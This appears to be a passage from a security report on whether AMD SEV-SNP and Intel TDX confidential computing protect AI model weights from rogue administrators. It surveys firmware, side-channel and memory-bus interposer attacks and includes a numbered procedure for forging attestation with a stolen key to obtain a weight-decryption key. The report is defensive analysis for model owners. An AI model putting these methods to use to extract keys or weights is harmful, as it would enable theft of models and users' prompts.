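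The Staleus attack makes the PSP use old data. The processor cores keep recent changes in their caches, and the PSP normally checks those caches before it uses main memory. XCA's *Staleus* (2026), from the ETH Zurich group's site for attacks on Infinity Fabric, shows that a hypervisor could turn this check off. The researchers used the old data to forge the PSP's record of a CVM, turn on the CVM's debug mode, and read and write its memory. They succeeded every time on an EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135 (Zen 5). AMD heard of the flaw in September 2025 and published a bulletin on 9 June 2026, according to the server maker Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

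#### Mior

The PSP apparently reads back what it has written to the RMP, and AMD's firmware took a correct result to mean that the table was in main memory. XCA's *Mior*, made public in November 2026, shows that a malicious host could send those reads and writes to a device it controls. The team used a graphics card, which returned the expected values. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table stayed blank, including the entry that protects the table.

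The hypervisor could then read and change CVM memory. The team also made a malicious virtual machine produce attestation reports with a harmless machine's launch measurement. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that reading and writing memory worked in all 1,000 attempts on one EPYC 9135. Mior also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. The team suspects Zen 3 and Zen 4 are vulnerable but had no equipment on which it could change their BIOS.

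The attacker needs a graphics card whose memory the host can control. A GPU inference server already has graphics cards, and the administrator can give the host that control by leaving confidential mode off.

AMD's SEV firmware fix for Mior is dated 12 August, three months before publication. The complete fix also requires platform firmware, which AMD planned to give server makers in December 2026, so owners could not yet install everything in mid-November. Server makers then have to turn that firmware into a BIOS update for each model. The earlier fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior, which is a separate flaw.

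#### Debugging after attestation

RMPocalypse, Staleus and Mior each let an attacker turn on a CVM's debug mode without the restart this normally requires. With Staleus, the CVM can pass an accurate attestation and receive the weight key before its memory becomes readable, so checking the debug flag at start-up wouldn't prevent the attack. The owner needs fixed firmware and a key-release policy that rejects older versions.

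A maintenance team that sorts these flaws by severity score may underestimate them. SecurityWeek reports a score of 6.0 out of 10 for RMPocalypse, and AMD gives Fabricked 5.9. The scoring formula lowers the score when an attack requires administrator privileges, which makes sense for most software but not here, where the administrator is the attacker.

### The signing keys of EPYC 7003 processors

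Raising the minimum firmware version normally excludes attestation keys stolen from older firmware. Shen and Qin found that this protection fails on the EPYC 7003 series (Milan), the first to support SEV-SNP.

AMD derives each version's key from a secret root seed in the chip. Each layer of firmware has a security version between 0 and 255, and in simplified form the derivation is:

s(v − 1) = H(s(v)), starting from s(255) = root seed

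Here s(v) is the secret for version v and H is a one-way hash. Firmware at version 8 receives s(8) and can calculate s(7), but it can't reverse the hash to find s(9). Anyone with the root seed can calculate the secret for every version.

The design therefore assumes that no firmware can obtain the seed. In their first attack, MilanLaunchy, Shen and Qin used old firmware and a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 to run their own code on the PSP. Their second attack, BadFuse, recovered the seed, which the chip stores in fuses (tiny switches that software can set only once). AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses but not from altering them.

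MilanLaunchy and BadFuse both require root access to the host and the ability to replace its firmware. An attacker with both can forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released. The researchers tested an EPYC 7413. They reported MilanLaunchy to AMD in January 2026 and BadFuse in April, and AMD published a security brief on MilanLaunchy in May.

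Most of the fixes Shen and Qin propose for BadFuse would change the processor's design, such as by write-protecting the fuses or removing a feature from the permanent start-up code. A list of approved chip identifiers wouldn't help, because the administrator could extract the seed from an approved server. The safest release policy would exclude the EPYC 7003 series.

### Processor behaviour that the host can influence

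*CacheWarp* (Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues, 2024) showed that a malicious hypervisor could exploit a flaw in the INVD instruction, which empties the caches, to discard a guest's recent changes before they left the cache. The guest then continued with old values, although AMD had promised that host software couldn't make a guest read out-of-date data. The researchers could redirect a program inside the CVM and gain higher privileges there. AMD responded by updating its processor code and raising the version numbers that appear in attestation reports.

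*StackWarp* (2026), also from the German research centre CISPA, attacks a guest's stack, the memory where a program keeps temporary data and the addresses it will return to. The processor's stack engine speeds up changes to the stack pointer, which marks the current position in the stack. Hyperthreading lets one physical core act as two logical cores, each running its own stream of instructions. AMD did not properly synchronise the stack engine's state between them, so the host could use one logical core to disturb a guest on the other.

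An attacker can shift a guest's stack pointer and change what the guest does next. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers used this to recover a 2,048-bit private key from one faulty signature, bypass the password checks for remote login and administrator commands, and run code in the guest's kernel. Removing interactive logins from a CVM would eliminate the two password checks as targets, but it wouldn't protect the kernel, and somebody who controls the kernel can read the weights.

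StackWarp affects processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, though only those from Zen 3 onwards support SEV-SNP. AMD released microcode (low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions) in July and October 2025, before the attack became public in January 2026. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the minimum microcode versions that a release policy should require.

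Shen and Qin describe EntrySign, a 2025 attack on the signature check for AMD's microcode updates, through which an attacker could load arbitrary microcode. The processor enforces much of SEV-SNP, so an attacker who can change how it carries out instructions can undermine the protection. AMD fixed the flaw with further updates.

#### Misleading the guest

The host can also attack a CVM through information it legitimately supplies. Shen and Qin cite Heckler and WeSee, two attacks from 2024 in which a malicious hypervisor sent interrupts that a guest wasn't prepared to handle. The guest's interrupt routines then changed its data in the attacker's favour.

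BadAML, a 2025 attack by Takekoshi and colleagues, exploits the ACPI tables that firmware uses to describe a server's hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest's kernel runs. The static launch measurement doesn't cover the tables, so a malicious host can insert its own code without changing the expected hash.

Shen and Qin recommend using the guest's privilege levels to defend against such attacks. This requires a guest image built to use them, which switching on SEV-SNP alone doesn't provide.

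### Leakage through caches and timing

Extracting all of a large model's weights through a side channel would be very slow, but the key that decrypts them is typically only 32 bytes long. An administrator who has already copied the encrypted weights could target the key instead.

Skyfall, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, obtained a key of this kind. It builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of AMD flaws disclosed in July 2025 that reveal data through the timing of instructions. AMD's existing fixes cleared sensitive data from the cache at the expected points, but not when a hypervisor deliberately made a guest fail to start. By then the processor had already cached part of the guest's saved state, and it left that data there.

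According to *SKYFALL*, AMD's processors also use short address codes to guess where in the cache to find data, and two different addresses can have the same code. Earlier attacks exploited codes derived from the virtual addresses that programs use. *SKYFALL* reports that physical and internal addresses also have such codes, which let an attacker sample data from memory that the hypervisor isn't allowed to read.

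The team recovered a guest's register values and a disk-encryption key on an EPYC server using only control of the hypervisor. For the demonstration, they had changed the test guest to pause while the key was in its registers. They say that in a real attack, the hypervisor could use an existing technique, SEV-Step, to advance the guest in small steps until the key appeared. AMD's microcode for Skyfall dates from 12 August, and the company planned platform firmware for November.

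AMD had said that Zen 5 was not vulnerable to two of the earlier Transient Scheduler Attacks. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD now lists both as affecting Zen 5, along with a new third variant. For on-premises servers, AMD calls for updates to the platform firmware and the operating system, and warns that the protection may reduce performance.

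#### Prompts and other input

In *CipherSteal* (2025), Yuan, Liu and colleagues recovered the input data of neural networks running in TEEs by analysing changes and repeats in the deterministic ciphertext. Shen and Qin include the paper in their survey of attacks on AMD's memory encryption.

A GPU reduces this exposure because it keeps most of a model's intermediate values in its own memory. The prompt and any offloaded key-value cache still pass through the CVM's ordinary memory, where an AMD server needs ciphertext hiding to block this kind of attack.

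A hypervisor can also learn about a guest by watching which memory pages it uses. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) describes how a hypervisor recovered confidential code written in WebAssembly, a portable program format, from an SEV-SNP guest this way. The researchers assumed that the attacker could identify the open-source software running the code, and that nobody had modified that software to hide its activity. Many inference servers meet the same conditions because they run standard versions of vLLM or SGLang. However, the experiment didn't involve a language model, and the serving program's code doesn't reveal the weights or the prompts.

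Fixes for side channels are less certain than fixes for faulty setup. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* discusses attacks through features that divide cache space and memory bandwidth among virtual machines. AMD considers all of these attacks outside SEV-SNP's published threat model.

### Flaws in TDX

TDX has no counterpart to AMD's PSP, and XCA says that this is why Staleus doesn't apply to it. But the TDX module is a complicated program with access to every trust domain's private memory, so an error in it can be just as serious.

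Google and Intel spent five months in 2025 examining version 1.5 of the TDX module. Intel describes the work in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* as an extension of a 2023 review. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on features added since version 1.0. These included live migration, which moves a running trust domain from one server to another, and partitioning, which allows further virtual machines inside a trust domain.

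The Google engineers reviewed the code by hand, wrote their own bug-finding tools, and used general-purpose AI models, including Gemini Pro. Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* reports that they found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements.

The most serious vulnerability, CVE-2025-30513, was in live migration. When a trust domain arrives on a new server, the module imports its security settings, including whether debugging is allowed. The module checked these settings before using them, but a malicious host could change them in between and turn a migratable trust domain into one that allowed debugging.

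The host could then read the trust domain's entire decrypted state, according to the Google researchers in SecurityWeek. It could keep monitoring the trust domain or build another one from the decrypted data. Migration can happen at any time in a trust domain's life, so an attacker could wait until the trust domain held the model weights. The flaw's effect was therefore very similar to that of RMPocalypse and Staleus, although its cause was different.

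Intel (2026) published an advisory and firmware updates on 10 February 2026 and rated the overall severity high. The latest module fixes all five vulnerabilities. The error was in the module's code, so the installed module version matters more than the processor model. TDX is available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, while fourth-generation support is limited to custom chips for cloud companies, according to CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities In Xeon's TDX Security Feature*.

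An owner can also avoid this attack by not allowing migration. Cloud providers use migration to move customers' machines during maintenance, but a server that runs one large model on its own GPUs has less need for it. Without migration, the owner would have to stop the model and restart it on another server.

#### Side channels in TDX

The 2026 disclosures also included CVE-2025-27572, a transient execution flaw in the same broad family as Skyfall that could expose sensitive data. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-27572* (2026) classes it as an information leak that privileged software can exploit.

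Attacks such as *CipherSteal* are harder on TDX. According to Wilke's dissertation on attacks against TEEs, TDX prevents the straightforward versions because host software can't read a trust domain's ciphertext.

The February fixes don't change Intel's policy of relying on the guest's software to defend against most other side channels. An inference program whose memory use depends on the user's prompt could reveal something about the prompt under either SEV-SNP or TDX.

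### Attacks and fixes since October 2025

The table gives the month in which each attack became public, which often differs from the month of the fix.

| Attack | Access needed | Result | Processors | Fix and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse, October 2025 | Hypervisor | Read and change CVM memory; forge attestation | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | AMD firmware, October 2025 |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Run code in the guest's kernel; recover keys | Zen 3, 4 and 5, among others | Microcode, July and October 2025 |
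| TDX live migration, February 2026 | Hypervisor; trust domain must allow migration | Read the entire trust domain | TDX module 1.5 | Updated module, February 2026 |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | BIOS and hypervisor | Read CVM memory; forge attestation | Fixes cover Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Platform firmware, November–December 2025 |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, May 2026 | Host root access and firmware | Forge attestation for any firmware version | EPYC 7413 (Zen 3) | MilanLaunchy brief, May 2026; proposed BadFuse remedies mostly need new hardware |
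| Staleus, June 2026 | Hypervisor | Read and change CVM memory | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | AMD bulletin, June 2026 |
| Mior, November 2026 | BIOS, hypervisor and a suitable device | Read and change CVM memory; forge attestation | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | SEV firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | Read register values and an encryption key | EPYC servers | Microcode, August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

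### Patching and hyperthreading

Fast patching can close a flaw before most potential attackers know how to use it. Owners who installed AMD's fixes for Fabricked in December 2025 were protected four months before the details became public. The StackWarp updates gave owners a lead of at least two months. The RMPocalypse fixes came out in the same month as the public description, so owners had no such lead.

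The release policy must then require the fixed version, which depends on the processor. For Fabricked, AMD gives a minimum SNP firmware version of 28 for the EPYC 9004 series but 5 for the newer 9005 series. Using 5 for both would let vulnerable 9004 servers receive the weight key. The 7003 series needs version 29 and a separate indicator that the fix is active.

Turning off hyperthreading removes the core sharing that StackWarp exploits. The Hacker News' report includes this advice, which is most useful until the microcode update is installed. Turning off hyperthreading doesn't address errors in setting up the RMP, the TDX migration flaw or the stolen seed on EPYC 7003. It wouldn't obviously stop Skyfall either, because Skyfall reads data left in a core's own cache after a failed launch.

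The slowdown depends on how much work the server's main processor does. A server that spends most of its time waiting for GPUs may lose little speed, while one that prepares many short requests at once could slow down noticeably. As with ciphertext hiding, the host's administrator controls the setting, so someone else has to confirm it.

### What the record means for an owner

An administrator can read the weights on an ordinary server with standard tools, but needs an unfixed flaw to read them on a patched CVM. Researchers found the published flaws by studying undocumented parts of the processor, often for months, and the vendors have repaired most of them. This is a real barrier for an employee with normal system administration skills.

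An attack becomes easier to carry out after it is published. Shen and Qin released the source code for their complete attack, and the Mior team has published its code too. An administrator still has to adapt the code to a particular server and perhaps replace its BIOS, but no longer has to discover the flaw. Protection then depends on whether a patch exists and whether the owner installs it.

Past flaws in AMD's design also suggest that another is likely. Within about thirteen months, ETH Zurich researchers published five attacks on the RMP's set-up or the PSP's connection to memory. Giersfeld and colleagues call the underlying weaknesses systemic. AMD repaired the settings behind Fabricked, but Mior reached the RMP through another fault in the same network. AMD's February 2026 bulletin included a debugging interface on the chip that a privileged attacker might enable. In its May bulletin,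 AMD (2026) listed another missing lock on the chip's routing settings.

Intel uses this record in its marketing, claiming in its *2026 Intel Platform Security Report* that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did between 2023 and 2025 (Intel, 2026). This is weak evidence that TDX is safer. The figure comes from AMD's competitor, partly reflects how hard people have looked for flaws, and counts a minor leak the same as a complete break. Despite Intel's lower count, Google's five-month review found a complete break in TDX.

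There is no public evidence that administrators have used these attacks. On 12 November 2026, the US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed none of the three Transient Scheduler flaws that affect Zen 5. But such catalogues are unlikely to record an insider who copies a model from a server they run.

Some attacks are easier to hide than others. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior interfere with SEV-SNP while it is starting, so an administrator can't use them on a CVM that is already running. The administrator would have to set up SEV-SNP again, which interrupts the service. Fabricked and Mior also leave a modified BIOS that another employee could compare with the approved copy. Staleus and Skyfall don't change the BIOS, so that comparison wouldn't reveal them.

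## What can an administrator do who can touch the server?

AMD and Intel can fix most software flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX with an update, but they can't do the same for attacks on the memory bus, the electrical connections between the processor and its memory modules. Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers published five such attacks on servers. The equipment cost from under $10 to about $1,000.

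### Why the memory bus is the weak point

The processor keeps its encryption keys inside the chip, where an attacker would need a specialised laboratory to reach them. The memory is on separate modules that technicians plug in and replace by hand. Anyone who has opened the case can put an interposer between a module and its slot, then record or alter the data passing through. *SecDDR* (2022), a research proposal for securing this connection, assumes that only the processor chip is safe from tampering and that an attacker can target all other hardware, including the bus and the modules.

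SEV-SNP and TDX encrypt the data on the bus, but their encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. It also doesn't guarantee that a read returns the latest value written. The processor still depends on the memory module to report its true size, store each value at the requested address and carry out every write. BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop each interfere with one of these functions. WireTap and TEE.fail only record the traffic and exploit the deterministic encryption.

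### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

Each memory module has a configuration chip that reports the module's capacity when the server starts. BadRAM changes that report so the module appears larger than it is. The extra addresses lead to memory already in use, which gives the attacker a second address, or alias, for a protected page. AMD's RMP guards the page's real address but treats the alias as ordinary memory. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the BadRAM team as saying that equipment costing less than $10 let them fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any SEV-protected virtual machine. AMD rated the flaw medium severity.

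The industry specification lets manufacturers write-protect the configuration chip. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, some manufacturers don't, and an attacker who has the module can remove the protection fairly easily.

Without write protection, an attacker may not need to touch the module. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes an attack called Download More RAM, in which researchers from Birmingham and Durham rewrote the chip with a script. They estimate that the unprotected product lines make up more than half of the market for high-performance consumer memory. The team attacked Windows 11 on consumer modules, not SEV-SNP or TDX. But an owner should check that a server's modules have write protection, because without it a remote administrator might be able to create aliases too.

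Intel requires firmware to look for aliases before TDX starts, and AMD added a start-up check in response to BadRAM. Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM gets past such checks because its interposer passes traffic normally while the server starts and redirects some addresses only after the checks are over. The interposer costs under $50 and works on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. Keysight (2025) reports that the attack let the researchers read and write the memory of SGX programs in plaintext and falsify the attestation of SEV-SNP virtual machines.

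WireTap, which also targets DDR4 memory, records traffic without changing it. The researchers used equipment costing about $1,000 to extract an SGX attestation key.

Neither DDR4 attack matters much to someone buying servers now. Intel (2025) describes both as specific to third-generation Xeon processors, which don't support TDX. AMD's DDR4 servers with SEV-SNP are the EPYC 7003 series, whose root seed has been stolen through software, and that is already a good reason to exclude them from the release policy. But the Battering RAM team told SecurityWeek that a more advanced interposer might work on DDR5, because the underlying problem remained. Within a year, researchers had published two attacks on DDR5.

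### TEE.fail

A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University made TEE.fail public in October 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team recorded memory traffic on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

The equipment captures only ciphertext, and only from one memory channel. TDX requires at least eight memory modules, which together have sixteen channels. The attacker therefore also has to control the host's operating system to steer the right data to the monitored channel and pause the protected program at the right moments.

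On Intel, the team's main target was the Provisioning Certification Key. This key certifies the attestation key that signs each report, so all TDX and SGX attestation from that processor depends on it. An Intel-signed program uses the key on the main processor and keeps its working data in main memory.

The program signs with ECDSA, a common algorithm that needs a new secret number, k, for every signature. To save time, it splits k into short pieces and looks up each piece in a table of values it has already calculated. Every lookup sends ciphertext across the bus. The researchers built a dictionary of the encrypted table entries, matched each lookup to an entry, and so worked out k piece by piece. The private key d then follows from the ordinary signing equation:

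d = (s × k − h) ÷ r (mod n)

Here r and s are the two parts of the signature, h is the hash of the signed message, and n is a constant of the algorithm. The attacker already knows all four and needs only k. One signing operation was enough to find it, and the processor was fully up to date according to Intel's attestation service.

#### How an unprotected machine passes as protected

Suppose a rogue administrator has extracted this key from one Intel server and has copied the encrypted weights. They can now obtain the weight key on a computer with no TEE:

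1. They create an attestation key of their own and certify it with the stolen key.
2. They write a report that contains the approved launch measurement, a current firmware version and a debug flag that is off.
3. They generate a key pair and put the hash of its public key and the release service's nonce in the report.
4. They sign the report and send it to the release service.
5. The service finds nothing wrong, encrypts the weight key with the attacker's public key and sends it back.

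The launch measurement is now just a number that the attacker has typed in. It no longer says anything about what software is running.

Requiring a separate report from the GPU doesn't prevent this. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own, without stealing NVIDIA's keys. A GPU's report shows that a real GPU is in confidential mode somewhere, but the verifier depends on the approved software in the CVM to request the report from the right GPU. If the CPU's report is forged, that software may not be running at all.

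The team tested this on applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers under TDX. One of them, a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

#### Why one broken chip affects all the others

By default, a verifier accepts a report from any genuine, up-to-date processor. Anyone who steals the key from one such chip can therefore sign a false report about any machine, even one that doesn't exist. An administrator could buy a suitable machine, extract its key at home over several weekends, and send forged reports to the company's release service without opening a server at work.

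A list of the owner's chips blocks this, because the forged report traces to a processor that isn't on the list. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, restricted to processors in places known to be physically secure. They report that several blockchain projects are introducing these lists, along with checks that a machine is in a trusted cloud data centre.

The administrator then has to extract a key from a listed chip, either inside the facility or from a server that somebody removed without deleting its entry. They can use that key from anywhere until the owner takes the chip off the list. The list also has to be outside the server administrators' control, or a rogue administrator could add their own machine.

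#### Taking keys directly

Besides attestation keys, the team extracted a private key directly from an SGX program used by Secret Network, a blockchain system, and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share. An inference cluster has a similar weakness if every server receives the same key for decrypting the model's weights, because tapping one server could expose the model they all run.

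On a Zen 5 server, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine, despite ciphertext hiding. This result is narrower than the one on Intel because the keys belonged to a program in the guest. The researchers don't report stealing AMD's own attestation key, which the separate security processor uses to sign reports.

This technique is poorly suited to extracting the weights directly, but a model owner using AMD could still lose the model this way, because anyone who extracted a CVM's private key could decrypt the weight key sent to it.

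### DDRop

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, is the first attack to interfere with DDR5 traffic rather than just record it, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). DDR5's redesigned command format makes the aliasing used in Battering RAM impractical. De Meulemeester and colleagues instead found a way to make selected writes disappear.

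A memory module discards a faulty command and alerts the processor. The interposer causes such a fault during a write and blocks the alert, so the old data stays in memory and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

The parts for one interposer cost $159 if someone builds ten, not counting development and assembly. The design files and firmware are public.

#### What the researchers did to TDX

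De Meulemeester and colleagues took control of TDX's secure page tables by interfering when the TDX module adds a page to them:

1. The attacker starts a trust domain of their own and leaves prepared data in a page of memory.
2. The host gives that page to the TDX module as part of a page table.
3. The module writes empty entries, but the interposer discards the writes.
4. The prepared data remains, and the processor uses it as page-table entries.

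The attacker's trust domain can then access any physical address. The method worked every time, and it doesn't require a bug in the victim's software because it relies on steps TDX performs whenever the host assigns memory this way.

The attacker's next options depend on the integrity mode. In the default mode, logical integrity, the attacker can overwrite another trust domain's control data, including its debug flag. The new data decrypts to random bits under the victim's key, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 97%.

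With debugging on, the hypervisor can copy the decrypted weights and users' prompts. The attacker then restores the original control data, and the victim keeps running with its attestation status unchanged. The debug flag would look normal if checked before or after the attack.

Cryptographic integrity blocks this attack, but it doesn't stop the attacker from altering their own trust domain, where the key is correct. The researchers overwrote the domain's launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload. The TDX module then returned a valid report containing the false value.

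A rogue administrator could use this to steal a model even with cryptographic integrity on. They would start a trust domain with an altered serving program, give it the approved measurement and request the weight key. Checking the report against a list of the owner's chips wouldn't prevent this, because the report comes from a listed processor. Measured boot wouldn't either, because altered start-up firmware can record the expected hashes for everything loaded after it. The researchers demonstrated the false report but not the theft of a model, though the report would pass the release service's checks. Cryptographic integrity therefore protects a model already running in another trust domain better than it protects the key for the next start.

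#### The effect on SEV-SNP

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact on SEV-SNP as more limited. DDRop can make an AMD virtual machine keep using old memory contents, but De Meulemeester and colleagues claim forged attestation only for TDX. The old data could still make a program's output wrong or undo a change to a security setting.

TEE.fail can extract keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine, and SEV-SNP has no equivalent of Intel's cryptographic integrity protection, so AMD isn't the safer choice against someone with physical access.

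| Attack | Cost of equipment | What researchers did on SEV-SNP | What researchers did on Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Under $10 | Faked attestation; put back doors in virtual machines | TDX checks for aliases at start-up |
| Battering RAM (DDR4) | Under $50 | Falsified attestation | Read and wrote SGX memory |
| WireTap (DDR4) | About $1,000 | Not a target | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
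| TEE.fail (DDR5) | Under $1,000 | Extracted signing keys from a guest program despite ciphertext hiding | Extracted the key that certifies TDX and SGX attestation |
| DDRop (DDR5) | $159 in parts | Made a guest use old data | Read another trust domain in the default mode; forged a launch measurement in both modes |

### The chipmakers' replies

AMD and Intel accept the researchers' findings but don't treat them as product flaws. AMD's bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), announces no plans for mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position on TEE.fail and listed fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

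NVIDIA's position is less clear. TEE.fail shows that an owner can't rely on NVIDIA to meet its stated goal of stopping leaks through interposers on main memory, even if the GPU works as designed.

The researchers object that vendors and service providers sell confidential computing as protection from the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues say its purpose is to keep data safe even from the cloud provider, whose employees can open the servers. Chuang and colleagues accept that the vendors never promised complete protection against physical attacks and designed server TEEs for data centres with a trustworthy operator. But they point out that many applications use the technology because their users don't trust the operator.

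The chipmakers can defend their technical documents more easily than their marketing. AMD excluded tampering with running memory in 2020, and Intel cites a 2021 publication for the limits of its encryption. But Intel also advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads in its 2026 security report, and a buyer could easily take that to cover attacks by a technician with physical access to the server.

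AMD sometimes fixes attacks it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD says the attack falls outside its threat model, but it released updates in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. Firmware could address that problem, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption engine with a microcode update.

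### How practical are the attacks in a staffed facility?

DDRop is the most serious of these attacks for an owner with current Intel servers. Its interposer takes minutes to install and runs at normal memory speed. After one visit, the attacker can do everything else through software, perhaps remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues name rogue technicians, system administrators and contractors with rack access as possible attackers, and also mention tampering during delivery.

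Besides access to the rack, DDRop assumes that the attacker controls the BIOS and either the hypervisor or the operating system. At a small site, one administrator may control all of these and have a key to the server room. At a larger one, a technician who can open the server may have no account on it, and the hypervisor's administrator may work in another city. The technician would then have to work with the administrator or take over the administrator's account.

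Installing the board also interrupts the server, because technicians normally have to switch it off to swap a memory module. This ends the CVM and removes the weights from its memory. After the restart, the server has to ask the release service for the key again, so the owner has a record of the request and can withhold the key if nobody can explain the restart. But memory modules do fail, and a technician can plausibly explain the restart by reporting a faulty one. If the interposer arrives inside a new server, there is no suspicious restart to notice.

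TEE.fail is harder to carry out in a working server room. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe earlier DDR5 interposers as passive devices that needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory bus, which made them easier to notice. A sensible attacker would carry out the attack elsewhere on their own machine, where nobody would see it. A list of approved chips is therefore a strong defence against TEE.fail but a weak one against DDRop.

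KU Leuven says an attacker with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving traces. That is a fair description of what software can detect, and DDRop's attack on the debug flag also restores what it changed. But the interposer has to stay in the server during the attack, so someone who opens the case and knows what a normal memory slot looks like could find it. Once the attacker has removed it, maintenance records and the log of key requests may be the only evidence left.

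There is no public evidence that anyone has used an interposer to steal a model. Most employees who want to copy weights would first try an easier route, such as the key holder's account or the computers that build the CVM image. Interposer attacks are more realistic when the model is valuable enough to attract an organised group that could recruit or pressure an insider.

### Defences

Some defences exist in products today, but each covers only part of the problem:

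- Start-up checks for aliases stop BadRAM in its original form but not Battering RAM.
- Cryptographic integrity on supported Xeon processors stops DDRop from changing another trust domain. It doesn't stop a forged launch measurement, and it doesn't hide repeated ciphertext from TEE.fail.
- Lists of approved chips stop keys stolen from other people's servers. They don't stop an attack on a listed server.

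A start-up check could also look for the interposer itself. An extra board slightly changes the electrical behaviour of the memory connection, and the server already measures some of that behaviour when it adjusts each module's timing. In principle, firmware could compare the results with a record from when the server was new. But memory timing also changes with temperature and replacement modules, so the check would raise false alarms. A board that runs at full speed, as DDRop's does, is harder to detect. The BIOS is also a poor place for the check, because the attacker is assumed to control it. No server is known to offer such a check as a defence against interposers.

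The lasting fix would be memory encryption that produces different ciphertext at each write and detects when old data has been put back. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption, but it protected at most 512 MB. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that stronger encryption to support as much as 1 TB on servers. They call for more research into encryption that is both strong and able to cover large memories, and they expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. *SecDDR* proposes a cheaper solution, which protects the connection to the memory module, but it is a research design, not a product.

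A buyer of AMD's EPYC 9006 generation should get a written answer on whether its unspecified mitigations for physical attacks cover recorded traffic and dropped writes.

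## What does it add when the owner runs the facility?

AMD and Intel sell confidential computing mainly to customers who rent servers and distrust the company that runs them. An owner who runs the facility has no such company to guard against, so the benefit depends on whom the owner wants to keep out.

In one case, an AI developer serves its own model on its own servers. It fears that an employee, or an intruder using that employee's account, will copy the weights, read users' prompts or alter answers. In another, an organisation such as a bank runs another company's proprietary model on its own servers. The model's developer wants to keep the weights from everyone at that organisation, including the managers who own the machines.

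### A developer and its own staff

A developer that runs its own facility has good reasons to doubt that it needs a confidential virtual machine (CVM). It chose its administrators and can watch and dismiss them. It also buys the servers, installs the firmware and locks the room. ANSSI advises cloud customers who fear targeted attacks by their provider to find one they trust or to use their own hardware with physical protection. The developer already uses its own protected hardware. ANSSI also considers confidential computing less secure in general than a local setup.

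Another objection is that other copies of the model may be unprotected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that weights normally exist unencrypted when training ends, before anyone prepares them for a protected server. An employee with access to the training storage can copy them there, as can a careless backup. A developer can destroy the readable copies after encrypting the model, or train it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Both are hard for a company whose researchers work on the model every day.

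The argument for a CVM is that it lets the many people with root access maintain the servers without being able to read the model weights. Suppose 40 people can become root on the inference servers, including on-call engineers, storage staff and contractors. They replace disks, install updates and restart services, and hardly any of them need to see the weights. On an ordinary server, root access lets all 40 read them anyway.

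Limiting how many accounts can reach the weights also reduces the risk from stolen accounts. If each account had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be 33% with 40 accounts and about 4% with four. The 1% is an invented figure, but the risk grows with the number of accounts whatever the true rate.

Firing the thief is a weak remedy, because the developer can't take back a copied file. The objections show that a developer doesn't need protection from itself as a company, but they don't address the risk of one dishonest person among 40. The confidential virtual machine (CVM) helps against that person only if they can't find a readable copy somewhere else.

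### ANSSI's verdict

In its October 2025 position paper, ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough to protect data from a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. Users who face that threat must avoid shared infrastructure run by a provider they can't trust. ANSSI encourages them to use confidential computing on dedicated hardware instead, as a further layer of security.

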